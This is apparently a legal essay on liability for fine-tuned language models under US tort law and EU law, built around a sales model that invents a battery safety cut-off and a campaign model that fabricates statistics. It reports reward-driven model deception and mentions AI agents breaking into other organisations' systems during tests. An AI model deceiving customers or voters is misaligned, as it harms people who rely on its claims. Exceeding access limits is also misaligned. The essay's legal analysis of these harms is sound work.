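**Hosted fine-tuning** is less certain. The developer provides both the model and the computers, much as Google allegedly did. But Google's services catered to Character.AI's particular needs, while a standard fine-tuning service works the same way for every customer who uploads a file. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), which Conway distinguished, the court found no substantial participation by a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. An automated upload service involves less collaboration than that, so it should not count as substantial participation either.

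**Paid engineering help** carries the most risk for the developer, but how much depends on what the engineers did. The Restatement's commentary says that technical advice about a component is not enough by itself to make its supplier liable. Fixing a formatting error in the training file counts as technical advice. But if an engineer recommends training on sales records and helps write the reward, the engineer has helped design the product, and the developer should expect to be held liable for the result.

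This rule can discourage developers from working closely with their customers. Close involvement lets a developer catch a dangerous reward before training starts, but it also gives an injured buyer a better claim against the developer. Courts could reduce this problem by treating safety checks differently from help with the design, because refusing a training job or asking for an accuracy test first does not integrate the model into a product.

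### Negligence and the malfunction doctrine

A negligence claim does not depend on whether a model is a product. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It also covers more situations, because product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution and so may not reach a developer that gives its weights away. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release is arguably commercial if the developer hopes to profit from other business that the release encourages. Without such a motive, only negligence is likely to apply.

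The buyer has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. Duty is the easiest to prove, because anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally has to take reasonable care. In *Garcia*, Conway found that releasing the app to the public could create such a duty because the defendants were in a position to control the risk. The marketing firm controlled the training. An open-weight developer loses control of the model once others download it, but before release it decides what to test and what warnings to publish.

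To prove breach against the marketing firm, the buyer can point to the cheap before-and-after test that the firm failed to run. Causation is harder to prove, because the buyer must show that the test would have made a difference. If the invented cut-off appears in 60 of 1,000 drafts for this battery case, a test that included the case would almost certainly have found it. But if it appears in only 1 of 10,000, an ordinary test would probably have missed it, and the firm has a good defence.

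Courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan discusses *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi allowed an inference of causation when a careless act increases the chance of a particular kind of accident and that accident then happens. Skipping an accuracy test increases the chance that a false safety claim gets published, so in a court that followed *Zuchowicz*, the buyer might reach a jury without proving exactly what the test would have found. Not every court allows this inference, and a claimant still needs evidence connecting the model's pitch to the injury.

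Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine to help injured people prove breach, since they may not know how a company trained its model and obtaining the records through litigation is expensive. Clear evidence that the model malfunctioned would be enough for a jury to find that its developer had been careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. The doctrine extends an old rule that lets juries infer negligence from accidents that rarely happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window.

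Ramakrishnan offers several ways to define a malfunction, and the invented cut-off fits some better than others:

- **The behaviour would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it.** This is uncertain, because fraud depends on the speaker's state of mind, and a model may not recognise its own fabrications.
- **The behaviour violates clear and specific expectations of safety.** This fits well, since people expect a description of a battery product not to invent a safety device.
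- **The behaviour contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model.** The retailer's instruction to stay true to the product description shows what the retailer intended. The buyer would need similar evidence about the marketing firm, or would have to show that the firm was negligent not to have such an intention.

The doctrine is less useful when several companies worked on the model, because a malfunction does not show whose carelessness caused it. Under the existing malfunction rule in product liability, the claimant must rule out causes that arose after the sale. A court that adopted Ramakrishnan's proposal should require similar evidence, which could come from running the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. If the fault appeared only after fine-tuning, the court should infer carelessness by the marketing firm and not by the developer.

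Ramakrishnan is cautious about holding open developers liable for what others do to their models. If a developer installs safeguards against defamation and a third party removes them by fine-tuning, Ramakrishnan finds it much less clear that the victim should be able to sue the original developer, because such claims might make open-source development too expensive. The same concern applies if the marketing firm's training removed honesty that the developer had worked to build into the model.

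A company that tests its model creates records that an injured person can later use in a negligence suit to show that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages companies from investigating risks, and thinks that changing the liability rules cannot solve the problem without regulation as well. Having no records may not protect the marketing firm, since failing to run an inexpensive test can itself be negligent.

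### Control over capabilities, and the case for narrower liability

Some scholars would write a separate rule for fine-tuning. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model can do, how it behaves and what risks it creates, and concludes that responsibility should follow control over those capabilities.

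Zhang's proposal would assign responsibility according to control over the model's capabilities, and the duty of care would last throughout fine-tuning instead of ending at delivery. It would also create a separate form of liability for training data. The foreseeability of new capabilities would be judged by an objective standard, so a fine-tuner could not escape liability by saying that it expected no change. Companies would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

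In the battery case, these rules would place most of the responsibility on the marketing firm, because it chose the sales records and the training method and could have measured the result. The objective standard would also address spillover, in which training for one purpose changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, as in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment.

"Control" is an imprecise term, though. The marketing firm controlled the reward but did not choose the silicone claim or the cut-off, and could not have predicted either. With hosted fine-tuning, the firm chooses the data while the developer decides which methods and settings to offer. Courts would still have to compare the two companies' choices, much as they do in negligence cases. The proposal's record-keeping requirement might be its most useful part, because it would preserve the evidence needed for any of these claims.

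Critics of broad developer liability worry that it would harm innovation. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball argues that software has driven American growth partly because software companies rarely face tort suits. Ball would prefer that AI companies and their business customers divide foreseeable risks by contract, and that the AI companies receive protection from tort claims in return. As a compromise, Ball considers a safe harbour that would protect companies that follow agreed safety practices.

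Developers reasonably fear unlimited liability. A developer may have thousands of downstream users, earn nothing from most of them, and have no way to inspect how they train the model. If every false pitch could lead to a suit against the developer, it might stop releasing weights, even though many businesses use them safely.

A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a gap in the contract proposal. The hardest cases involve an injured third party who has no contract with the AI company. The buyer of the battery case, for example, never agreed to anything with the developer or the marketing firm. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but companies have little reason to offer generous terms to people who aren't part of the negotiation, so lawmakers would have to require such terms.

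A safe harbour is more promising for this problem if its conditions are specific. A developer could earn protection by testing its base model under sales prompts and publishing a warning about sales training. If a general safety policy were enough, the buyer would lose a claim and get nothing in return.

### Aiding and abetting

A company can also be liable for knowingly helping someone else commit a tort. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by Islamic State. The group had used their platforms as everyone else did, and the companies had given the attack no special help. The claim arose under a federal anti-terrorism statute, but courts use the decision's reasoning in other cases.

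Conway distinguished *Taamneh* in *Garcia* because Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and catered to Character.AI's needs. Liability also required that Google actually knew the product was defective, not just that it was careless about the danger. Garcia's allegation that Google's internal research had identified the dangers of the underlying model could support an inference that Google had this knowledge.

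This theory requires actual knowledge, so it fits the battery case poorly. An open-weight developer offers the same download to everyone and knows nothing about the retailer's pitches. Even a developer that hosts the model would usually know only that a customer wanted to sell more. The theory becomes plausible if the developer's own tests showed the model inventing safety features and its engineers kept helping the marketing firm.

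### Why the silicone buyers lose these claims

The silicone buyers lost only money, so the economic-loss rule defeats most of the claims above, even with strong evidence that fine-tuning caused the falsehood. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. If the battery case sets fire to a buyer's desk, the buyer may be able to recover the cost of the desk, but a buyer whose case is merely worth $6 less than its price has no product liability claim for the difference.

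Ordinary negligence claims fail for a similar reason, because companies have a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives an example very close to the phone case, in which a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. The consumer has no claim against the developer under existing negligence law, and the program cannot be liable either, so Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black-hole".

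The proposed solution would expand the duty of care by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. This would allow some claims for financial loss without making companies pay for every disappointing purchase. However, it might not help the silicone buyers, because they would still have to show that the model's mistake was close enough to fraud. Ramakrishnan's alternative test, based on clear expectations of safety, is no better for them, because whether a phone case is silicone doesn't affect anyone's safety. Courts have not yet adopted either version.

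Fraud law compensates financial loss, but the buyers would struggle to prove that any of the companies had the required state of mind. A claim for aiding and abetting fails without an underlying fraud. The remaining tort, negligent misrepresentation, is hard to use against the marketing firm or the developer because neither gave the buyers information directly.

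## Who counts as manufacturer or provider under European Union law

American courts have not settled whether a language model is a product. In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by their defective products, however careful they were, and a company that modifies someone else's product can become its manufacturer. The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company with most of the regulatory duties over an AI system or model. A company that fine-tunes a model can be a manufacturer under the directive, a provider under the Act, both or neither.

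The examples below assume that the marketing firm, the retailer and the buyers are all in the EU.

### Which models the new rules cover

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Older products remain covered by the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product doesn't mention software. A base model released in 2025 would normally fall under the old rules, and a fine-tuned version that the marketing firm delivers in January 2027 would fall under the new ones. For the next few years, the new rules may apply to more fine-tuners than developers.

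An update can bring an older model under the new rules. According to DataGuidance, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, after which the product counts as newly supplied. A sales model that keeps training on shoppers' choices could therefore count as a new product even if no one announces a new version.

The directive excludes free and open-source software only when its supplier acts outside the course of a commercial activity, and supply can be commercial even if nobody pays. The exclusion would probably cover a hobbyist's model, but probably not a model whose weights a company publishes to attract customers to its cloud service.

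The marketing firm can't rely on the exemption because it sells its work. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of central and south-eastern Europe, notes that under Austria's draft law, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product may still be liable for the software's defects.

### Whether a false sentence is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

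The battery case burned because of a false promise, which is a problem for the injured buyer because information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court was applying the 1985 directive, but the recitals to the new directive also exclude information from the definition of a product.

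The buyer would have to argue that the software itself is at fault, not just the sentence it produced. A program that invents safety devices when asked to describe a battery product is malfunctioning, whereas a newspaper can print bad advice and still work as intended. The distinction is reasonable, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

A claim could also treat the battery case itself as the defective product. A court judging its safety must consider how it was presented, and a buyer who reads about an automatic cut-off expects the case to have one. But the manufacturer never promised a cut-off, and it would argue that any defect arose after it sold the case, when the retailer published the pitch.

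### Developer, fine-tuner and retailer

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The buyer doesn't have to show that the component maker helped design the product, which American law requires when the component itself was sound. If the base model already made up safety features before it was optimized for sales, its developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component of the sales model.

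A developer outside the EU remains liable, but suing it may be difficult. The directive therefore also makes the importer of the product or component liable. A marketing firm that downloads a Chinese or American model and supplies its own version to an EU retailer is arguably the importer of the base model, in which case it could be liable for the base model's flaws as well as any it introduced.

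Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer. A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer makes it, or authorises or consents to someone else making it.

With hosted fine-tuning, the developer runs the training on its own servers, so the modification is almost certainly within its control. Open weights are harder to classify. A licence that lets anyone modify the model looks like consent, but under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible. A developer could argue that a general licence to strangers is closer to making modification possible than to approving a particular training job.

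A developer that consented to the fine-tuning can't escape liability by showing that a substantial modification introduced the defect after release. Hacker and Holweg conclude that a developer is generally not liable for defects introduced by fine-tuning, but they assume that the developer no longer controls the modified model. That assumption is reasonable for leaked weights but doubtful for a hosted service.

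The marketing firm might still count as a manufacturer even if the developer had consented, because the directive also includes any company that develops a product or puts its own name or trademark on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise treats a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand as the agent's manufacturer.

The retailer is hard to hold liable under the directive because it only distributes the battery case, though it is the easiest defendant to hold liable under American law. A distributor is liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the buyer's request. The retailer would become a manufacturer of the case if it sold the case under its own brand, and of the model if it fine-tuned the model for its own use.

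Denmark may treat distributors more strictly. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes a Danish proposal to keep an existing rule that requires a distributor to prove it did not make the product dangerous. The rule would suit a case where the retailer's own pitch caused the danger, but it's uncertain whether the directive allows it.

| Company | How it could be liable under the directive | Its main defence |
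|---|---|---|
| Developer of an open-weight model | Made a defective base model or component | The fine-tuning created the defect |
| Developer that hosts the fine-tuning | As above, and may have controlled the modification | The model was not defective |
| Marketing firm | Developed, branded or substantially modified the model | The model was not defective, or its training did not affect the defective part |
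| Retailer | Only in special cases, such as selling under its own brand | It named its supplier in time |
| Manufacturer of the battery case | Made the case | The false promise came later, from someone else |

### When a modification is substantial

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification in two ways. If EU or national product-safety rules already set a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. If they don't, the change must meet both of these conditions:

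1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
2. It introduces a new danger, alters an existing one or raises the risk.

If the fallback test applies, training a model to increase sales could meet the second condition by making it invent safety features more often. The first condition is less certain, because the developer of a general-purpose model may well have listed fine-tuning for marketing in its risk assessment. The marketing firm could then argue that its modification was foreseen and therefore not substantial. This creates an odd incentive, because a developer that carefully considers its customers' plans makes it harder to shift responsibility to them.

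### The exemptions in Article 11

A company covered by the directive can avoid liability by proving one of the exemptions in Article 11. A company is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service, or if the product is defective because it complied with a legal requirement. Four other exemptions matter more to the battery case.

An open-weight developer's natural defence is that the defect probably arose after it released the model. Running the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt could prove this. A manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect is due to software, updates or substantial modifications within its control, or to a lack of updates needed for safety.

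A component maker is exempt from liability if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions that product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The model's developer could use this defense by pointing to the marketing firm's decision to reward sales and ignore accuracy.

A company that is liable only because it modified a product is exempt if the modification did not affect the defective part. This works well for a machine with separate parts, such as a car with new brakes and a faulty seat belt. A neural network does not have separate parts like this, because changing some weights can affect its behaviour on any subject. To use the exemption, the marketing firm would probably have to show that the base model made the same false promise about as often.

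The exemption also shifts the burden of proof. An American buyer who relies on rates of false statements has to show that training more than doubled the rate. If the marketing firm counts as manufacturer of the whole fine-tuned model, an EU buyer only has to show that the model was defective and caused the injury. The firm then has to prove that the defect was unrelated to its training.

A firm is exempt from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect. This depends on scientific and technical knowledge in general, so a firm can't plead its own ignorance. The defence would probably fail for a model delivered in 2027, when a simple before-and-after test could reveal the problem. Member states can also restrict it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

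### Disclosure and presumptions

Many European courts give claimants much less access to a company's documents than American courts do. Under the directive, a buyer who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence such as the reward used in training, saved copies of the model and any accuracy tests. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

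The court can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, so raw training logs might not be enough. Reed Smith notes that a company may have to compile and organise evidence, and that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A marketing firm may therefore have to hand over a memo its in-house lawyer wrote about invented claims.

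The buyer has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, a court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

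The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. A promise of a cut-off that doesn't exist looks like a malfunction to anyone who has the product description, but the marketing firm would say the malfunction wasn't obvious to the shopper. The directive doesn't specify who must find the malfunction obvious.

In technically complex cases, a buyer who would face excessive difficulty proving the claim even after disclosure only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. A buyer with no evidence beyond the fire would still lose, so Hacker and Holweg slightly overstate this presumption when they call it a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive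 permits it.

### Why the silicone claim falls outside the directive

The directive compensates people for three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

The directive covers financial losses that result from such damage, like wages lost after a burn, but not financial loss alone. The buyers of the $20 phone case received a safe, working case worth about $6 less than they paid, so they have neither an unsafe product nor damage that the directive compensates. In a larger example reported by ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses. The directive doesn't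 cover that lost money either.

In the version where someone is hurt, the new rules cover the buyer's burns and burned desk, but not the battery case itself. The property claim can be small because the new rules remove the old €500 threshold.

Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. The injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company's identity. The right to sue expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period for the modified product, so fine-tuning an old model can make a claim possible again.

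The silicone buyers should rely on sales law instead. The directive doesn't affect contract claims, and EU consumer law requires goods to match the seller's description. The retailer can't defend against such a claim by saying that a model wrote the description.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. At least five had done so by the start of December. Wolf Theiss lists Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, and Reed Smith adds Lithuania. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9.

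Many other countries will miss the deadline or barely meet it. In late November, Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Poland's government had not yet sent its proposal to parliament. Reed Smith surveyed all 27 countries in late summer and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

The delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce an untransposed directive against a company. A buyer in Warsaw whose battery case catches fire in January might have to rely on Poland's old rules, while a buyer in Berlin could use the new ones. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Bulgaria's draft would partly solve this by applying retroactively to products placed on the market after December 8.

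### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider of an AI system

Under the AI Act, the provider must document, test and register AI, and answer to regulators. The act does not give an injured buyer a right to compensation, but a breach of it can help prove a claim under other law.

The act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as an interface for users. Article 25 applies to high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg describe three ways in which another company can become the provider of one:

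- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company can become a provider by the last route without expecting to. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department that runs a few job applications through ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

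None of the three routes applies to the phone case. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, but not writing product descriptions. Certain election uses are high-risk, which matters to the campaign.

The EU amended the act in 2026 through the AI omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Hacker and Holweg wrote before these amendments, so a company should check its position against the amended text.

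The act's ban on harmful manipulation and deception applies whatever the level of risk, and has been in force since February 2025. It covers deceptive techniques only if they are "purposefully" deceptive and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A $6 loss is unlikely to count as significant harm. The fire is serious enough, but no company chose to promise a cut-off, and it is debatable whether training a model to sell makes the claims it invents purposefully deceptive.

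### The one-third guideline for models

Article 25 doesn't mention modifying a general-purpose model, which is what the marketing firm did. A recital to the act suggests only that a company that fine-tunes a model should have duties limited to the fine-tuning. The Commission issued guidelines in 2025 to fill the gap, and *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, explains how they work.

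A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers it an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

A standard approximation shows how far a typical fine-tuning job falls below that line. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

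C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. El and Zou trained on 1,024 items per task. If each item was about 1,000 tokens long, one pass through the data would use about a million. Meta reports training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reports about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
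| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ operations | 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations |
| One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on a million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Fine-tuning runs needed to reach one third | 5 million | 12 million |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number of tokens. A powerful graphics chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so even El and Zou's longest runs, at about two hours, would use at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold for Llama is about 33,000 times higher.

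The marketing firm would therefore almost certainly not become a provider based on computing alone. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether repeated modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. This is sensible for a company that continually retrains a large model, but it makes no practical difference to a firm that would need five million runs to reach the threshold.

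A firm that did cross the line would owe the duties in Article 53, such as documenting the model and summarising its training content, but only for its own modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one would be presumed to do so too, and the firm would also have to notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand information from providers and fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

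The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, unless the modified model goes on the market under another company's name. This is strange for open-weight models, because the developer may never learn that the marketing firm exists. The developer could demand reports from everyone who fine-tunes its model, but it could lose the act's open-source exemptions if its licence terms restrict the freedom to use or modify the model.

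### Adding a test of changed risk

Hacker and Holweg accept the one-third threshold but object to using it alone, because a small dataset or a new system prompt can make a model behave much worse. They would therefore also treat a company as a provider if an assessment showed that its modification created a major risk, however little computing the modification used.

The assessment is based partly on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a company lists the ways a product could fail, then rates how severe each failure would be, how often it might happen and how easily someone would detect it. Hacker and Holweg combine this with consequence scanning, which considers the effects on everyone involved.

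An invented safety feature would rate high on severity. It might be rare, but the shopper has almost no way to detect it. An invented material is more common and less harmful. A marketing firm could work this out in an afternoon, but it would need to test the model to learn how often each happens.

The training method also matters in their scheme. They treat light fine-tuning as generally insubstantial unless the assessment finds a major risk, but they treat training on human or AI feedback as substantial unless the company can show that the model's risks stayed the same. Rewarding pitches that simulated shoppers preferred is very close to training on AI feedback, so the marketing firm would probably be a provider unless its tests showed that the risks hadn't changed.

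This approach is better suited to optimization-induced deception than a threshold based only on computing. But "major risk" is vague, so two firms with the same results could reach different conclusions. It isn't clear that Llama's small increase in misleading sales pitches would count, while the near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts probably would. A written assessment can also miss the unexpected changes in behaviour that worry Hacker and Holweg, because those are the changes a company is least likely to list in advance.

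Provider status may also be the wrong remedy, because the copyright policy and training data summary it requires would do little to stop a model from inventing a cut-off. Hacker and Holweg partly address this by proposing intermediate duties for companies that modify models. Substantial modifications would require a proportionate risk evaluation before release, and minor ones would require only internal analysis and documentation. The evaluation would help the battery-case buyer much more than the act's existing paperwork.

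### Should a provider always be a manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg want provider status under the AI Act and manufacturer status under the Product Liability Directive to coincide. Article 4(18) of the directive adopts the threshold for substantial modification in product-safety law where one exists. They regard the AI Act as the specific product-safety law for AI, so they would use its definition instead of the one in the EU's general product-safety regulation. A company that became a new provider by substantially modifying a model would then also become its manufacturer if it met the directive's other conditions.

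A single test would be simpler for companies and would prevent a modification from being substantial under only one of the two laws. But the AI Act's definition fits the sales model poorly, because it concerns changes to AI systems that the original conformity assessment did not anticipate, and a general-purpose model for writing sales pitches never goes through such an assessment. Hacker and Holweg apply the definition to models only by analogy. A court could reasonably decide that the AI Act sets no threshold here and use the directive's fallback test.

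The bigger danger is that a court might accept their link between the two laws but reject their test of changed risk. The court would then have only the Commission's one-third guideline to apply, and almost no fine-tuner will ever meet that threshold. A rule designed to spare small companies paperwork would determine whether an injured person can sue the company that made a model dangerous. The guideline does not bind courts or address compensation.

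Hacker and Holweg seem to recognise that the two categories can't match perfectly, since elsewhere in the article they accept that a fine-tuner could be liable as a manufacturer even if it is not a provider. The weaker claim that becoming a provider could be enough to make a company a manufacturer, but shouldn't be necessary, is more convincing. It also fits the directive's wording better, because a company can be a manufacturer just by developing a product or selling it under its own name.

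### National tort law

Each member state's own tort law covers harms outside the directive, such as damage to reputation, and claims against companies that are not manufacturers, including the retailer. These claims usually require proof of fault, and the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions don't apply to them.

Germany's main tort provision protects interests such as health and property but does not cover purely financial loss, while French law allows compensation for any kind of damage that someone's fault has caused. A silicone buyer would therefore have a better chance of winning a negligence claim against the marketing firm in France, although a contract claim against the retailer would still be easier.

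Hacker and Holweg expect courts in these cases to use the AI Act's requirements as a guide to reasonable care. They also point out that in Germany and some other countries, a person can sue over the breach of a statute that protects individuals. They think the AI Act clearly qualifies because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of its provisions, such as the ban on manipulation, are likely to qualify, but a duty to keep technical documentation is less likely to, because it mainly helps regulators and other companies.

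In the *Autocomplete* case (2013), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions that its software produced. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once it learned that one violated someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to language models and to the companies that fine-tune them.

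A duty to act only after notice would help later victims more than the first. If a shopper reports the invented cut-off and the retailer leaves the pitch online, the next injured buyer has a strong case. A buyer injured before anyone complained has to show that the companies should have checked the pitch earlier. The danger of a false safety claim is a good reason to require that check.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

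The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

The phone-case buyers would have gained little from it. The disclosure rules would not have covered a sales model, because it isn't high-risk. The presumption would have applied to such a model only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The buyers would still have needed to show fault and a kind of loss that national law compensates.

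In October 2026, the parties in the European Parliament that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call dangerous junk instead of innovation. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

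Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The Commission takes a similar view. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has repeatedly described the act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Uuk names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law, so the division isn't strictly along party lines.

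The revised Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers and defective software that injures people, so the charger comparison supports new rules less than it seems to. The stronger case for new rules is that the directive doesn't compensate purely financial loss or cover a model that causes harm during testing, before anyone puts it on the market or into service. The testing gap had become urgent by October, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

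Kokalari's concern about adding rules before the existing ones take effect is reasonable, especially for small companies. But the AI Act can't replace liability rules, because a fine paid to a regulator doesn't compensate the injured buyer. Reviving the 2022 text wouldn't be enough. A new proposal would help more if it gave claimants access to evidence about any model that plausibly caused their loss, including one that only writes product descriptions.

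## Deception aimed at voters

Unlike the silicone buyers and the burned buyer, a misled voter usually can't point to something they lost. Suppose the campaign version invents the statistic that the opposing candidate, a city councillor, missed 70% of the council's votes, when the true figure is 7%. A voter who believes it would struggle to prove that the message changed their vote, and a single vote almost never decides an election.

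A donor who gave the campaign $50 because of the 70% figure is in a better position than a voter, since the donor lost money and fraud law protects donors as well as buyers. But a staff member who trusted the model would lack the state of mind that fraud requires.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects a good deal of false political speech, so courts might strike down a new law that let misled voters sue.

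### False statements and the First Amendment

The leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), concerned a lie about a military honor rather than an election. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the armed forces. A federal statute made the lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the statute down by six votes to three.

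No opinion had a majority. Four justices applied a very demanding test, while Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a milder one and reached the same result. All six accepted that the government can punish lies that cause a recognised legal harm, as fraud and defamation do, but rejected the idea that a statement loses protection just because it is false. Breyer added that political lies are more likely to affect behaviour, but that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because officials could use the power against their opponents.

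The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, applied this reasoning to campaigns in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). Minnesota had made it a crime to publish campaign material with a false statement about the effect of a ballot question, if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The court struck the law down because opponents could answer false claims publicly, and because anyone could file a complaint, which let rivals use the law to tie up a campaign in the weeks before a vote.

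That decision covers deliberate lies, so a campaign that believed its model's statistic has an even stronger defence.

The Eighth Circuit went further in August 2026, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. Minnesota bans statements that a person knows to be materially false and makes with the intent to stop somebody from voting. Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep telling people that felons can't vote until they complete their sentences, although a state statute lets them vote once they leave prison. Judge David Stras held that the First Amendment protects these statements. The state had compared its law to a ban on fraud, but Stras answered that fraud requires a listener to act on the lie and be harmed by it, while Minnesota's law required only that the speaker meant to mislead.

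The element missing in Stras's analysis is proof of reliance and harm. A law that required it would be safer from challenge, but few misled voters could use the law because reliance and harm are hard to prove.

### The election-deepfake laws

More than 20 states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Few of these laws would cover the 70% message, because it is plain text and doesn't depict the councillor saying or doing anything. The laws are relevant here mainly because court rulings on them show how far a state can restrict deceptive election messages.

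California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 banned deceptive election audio and video and let any recipient sue for damages. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label reported deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws.

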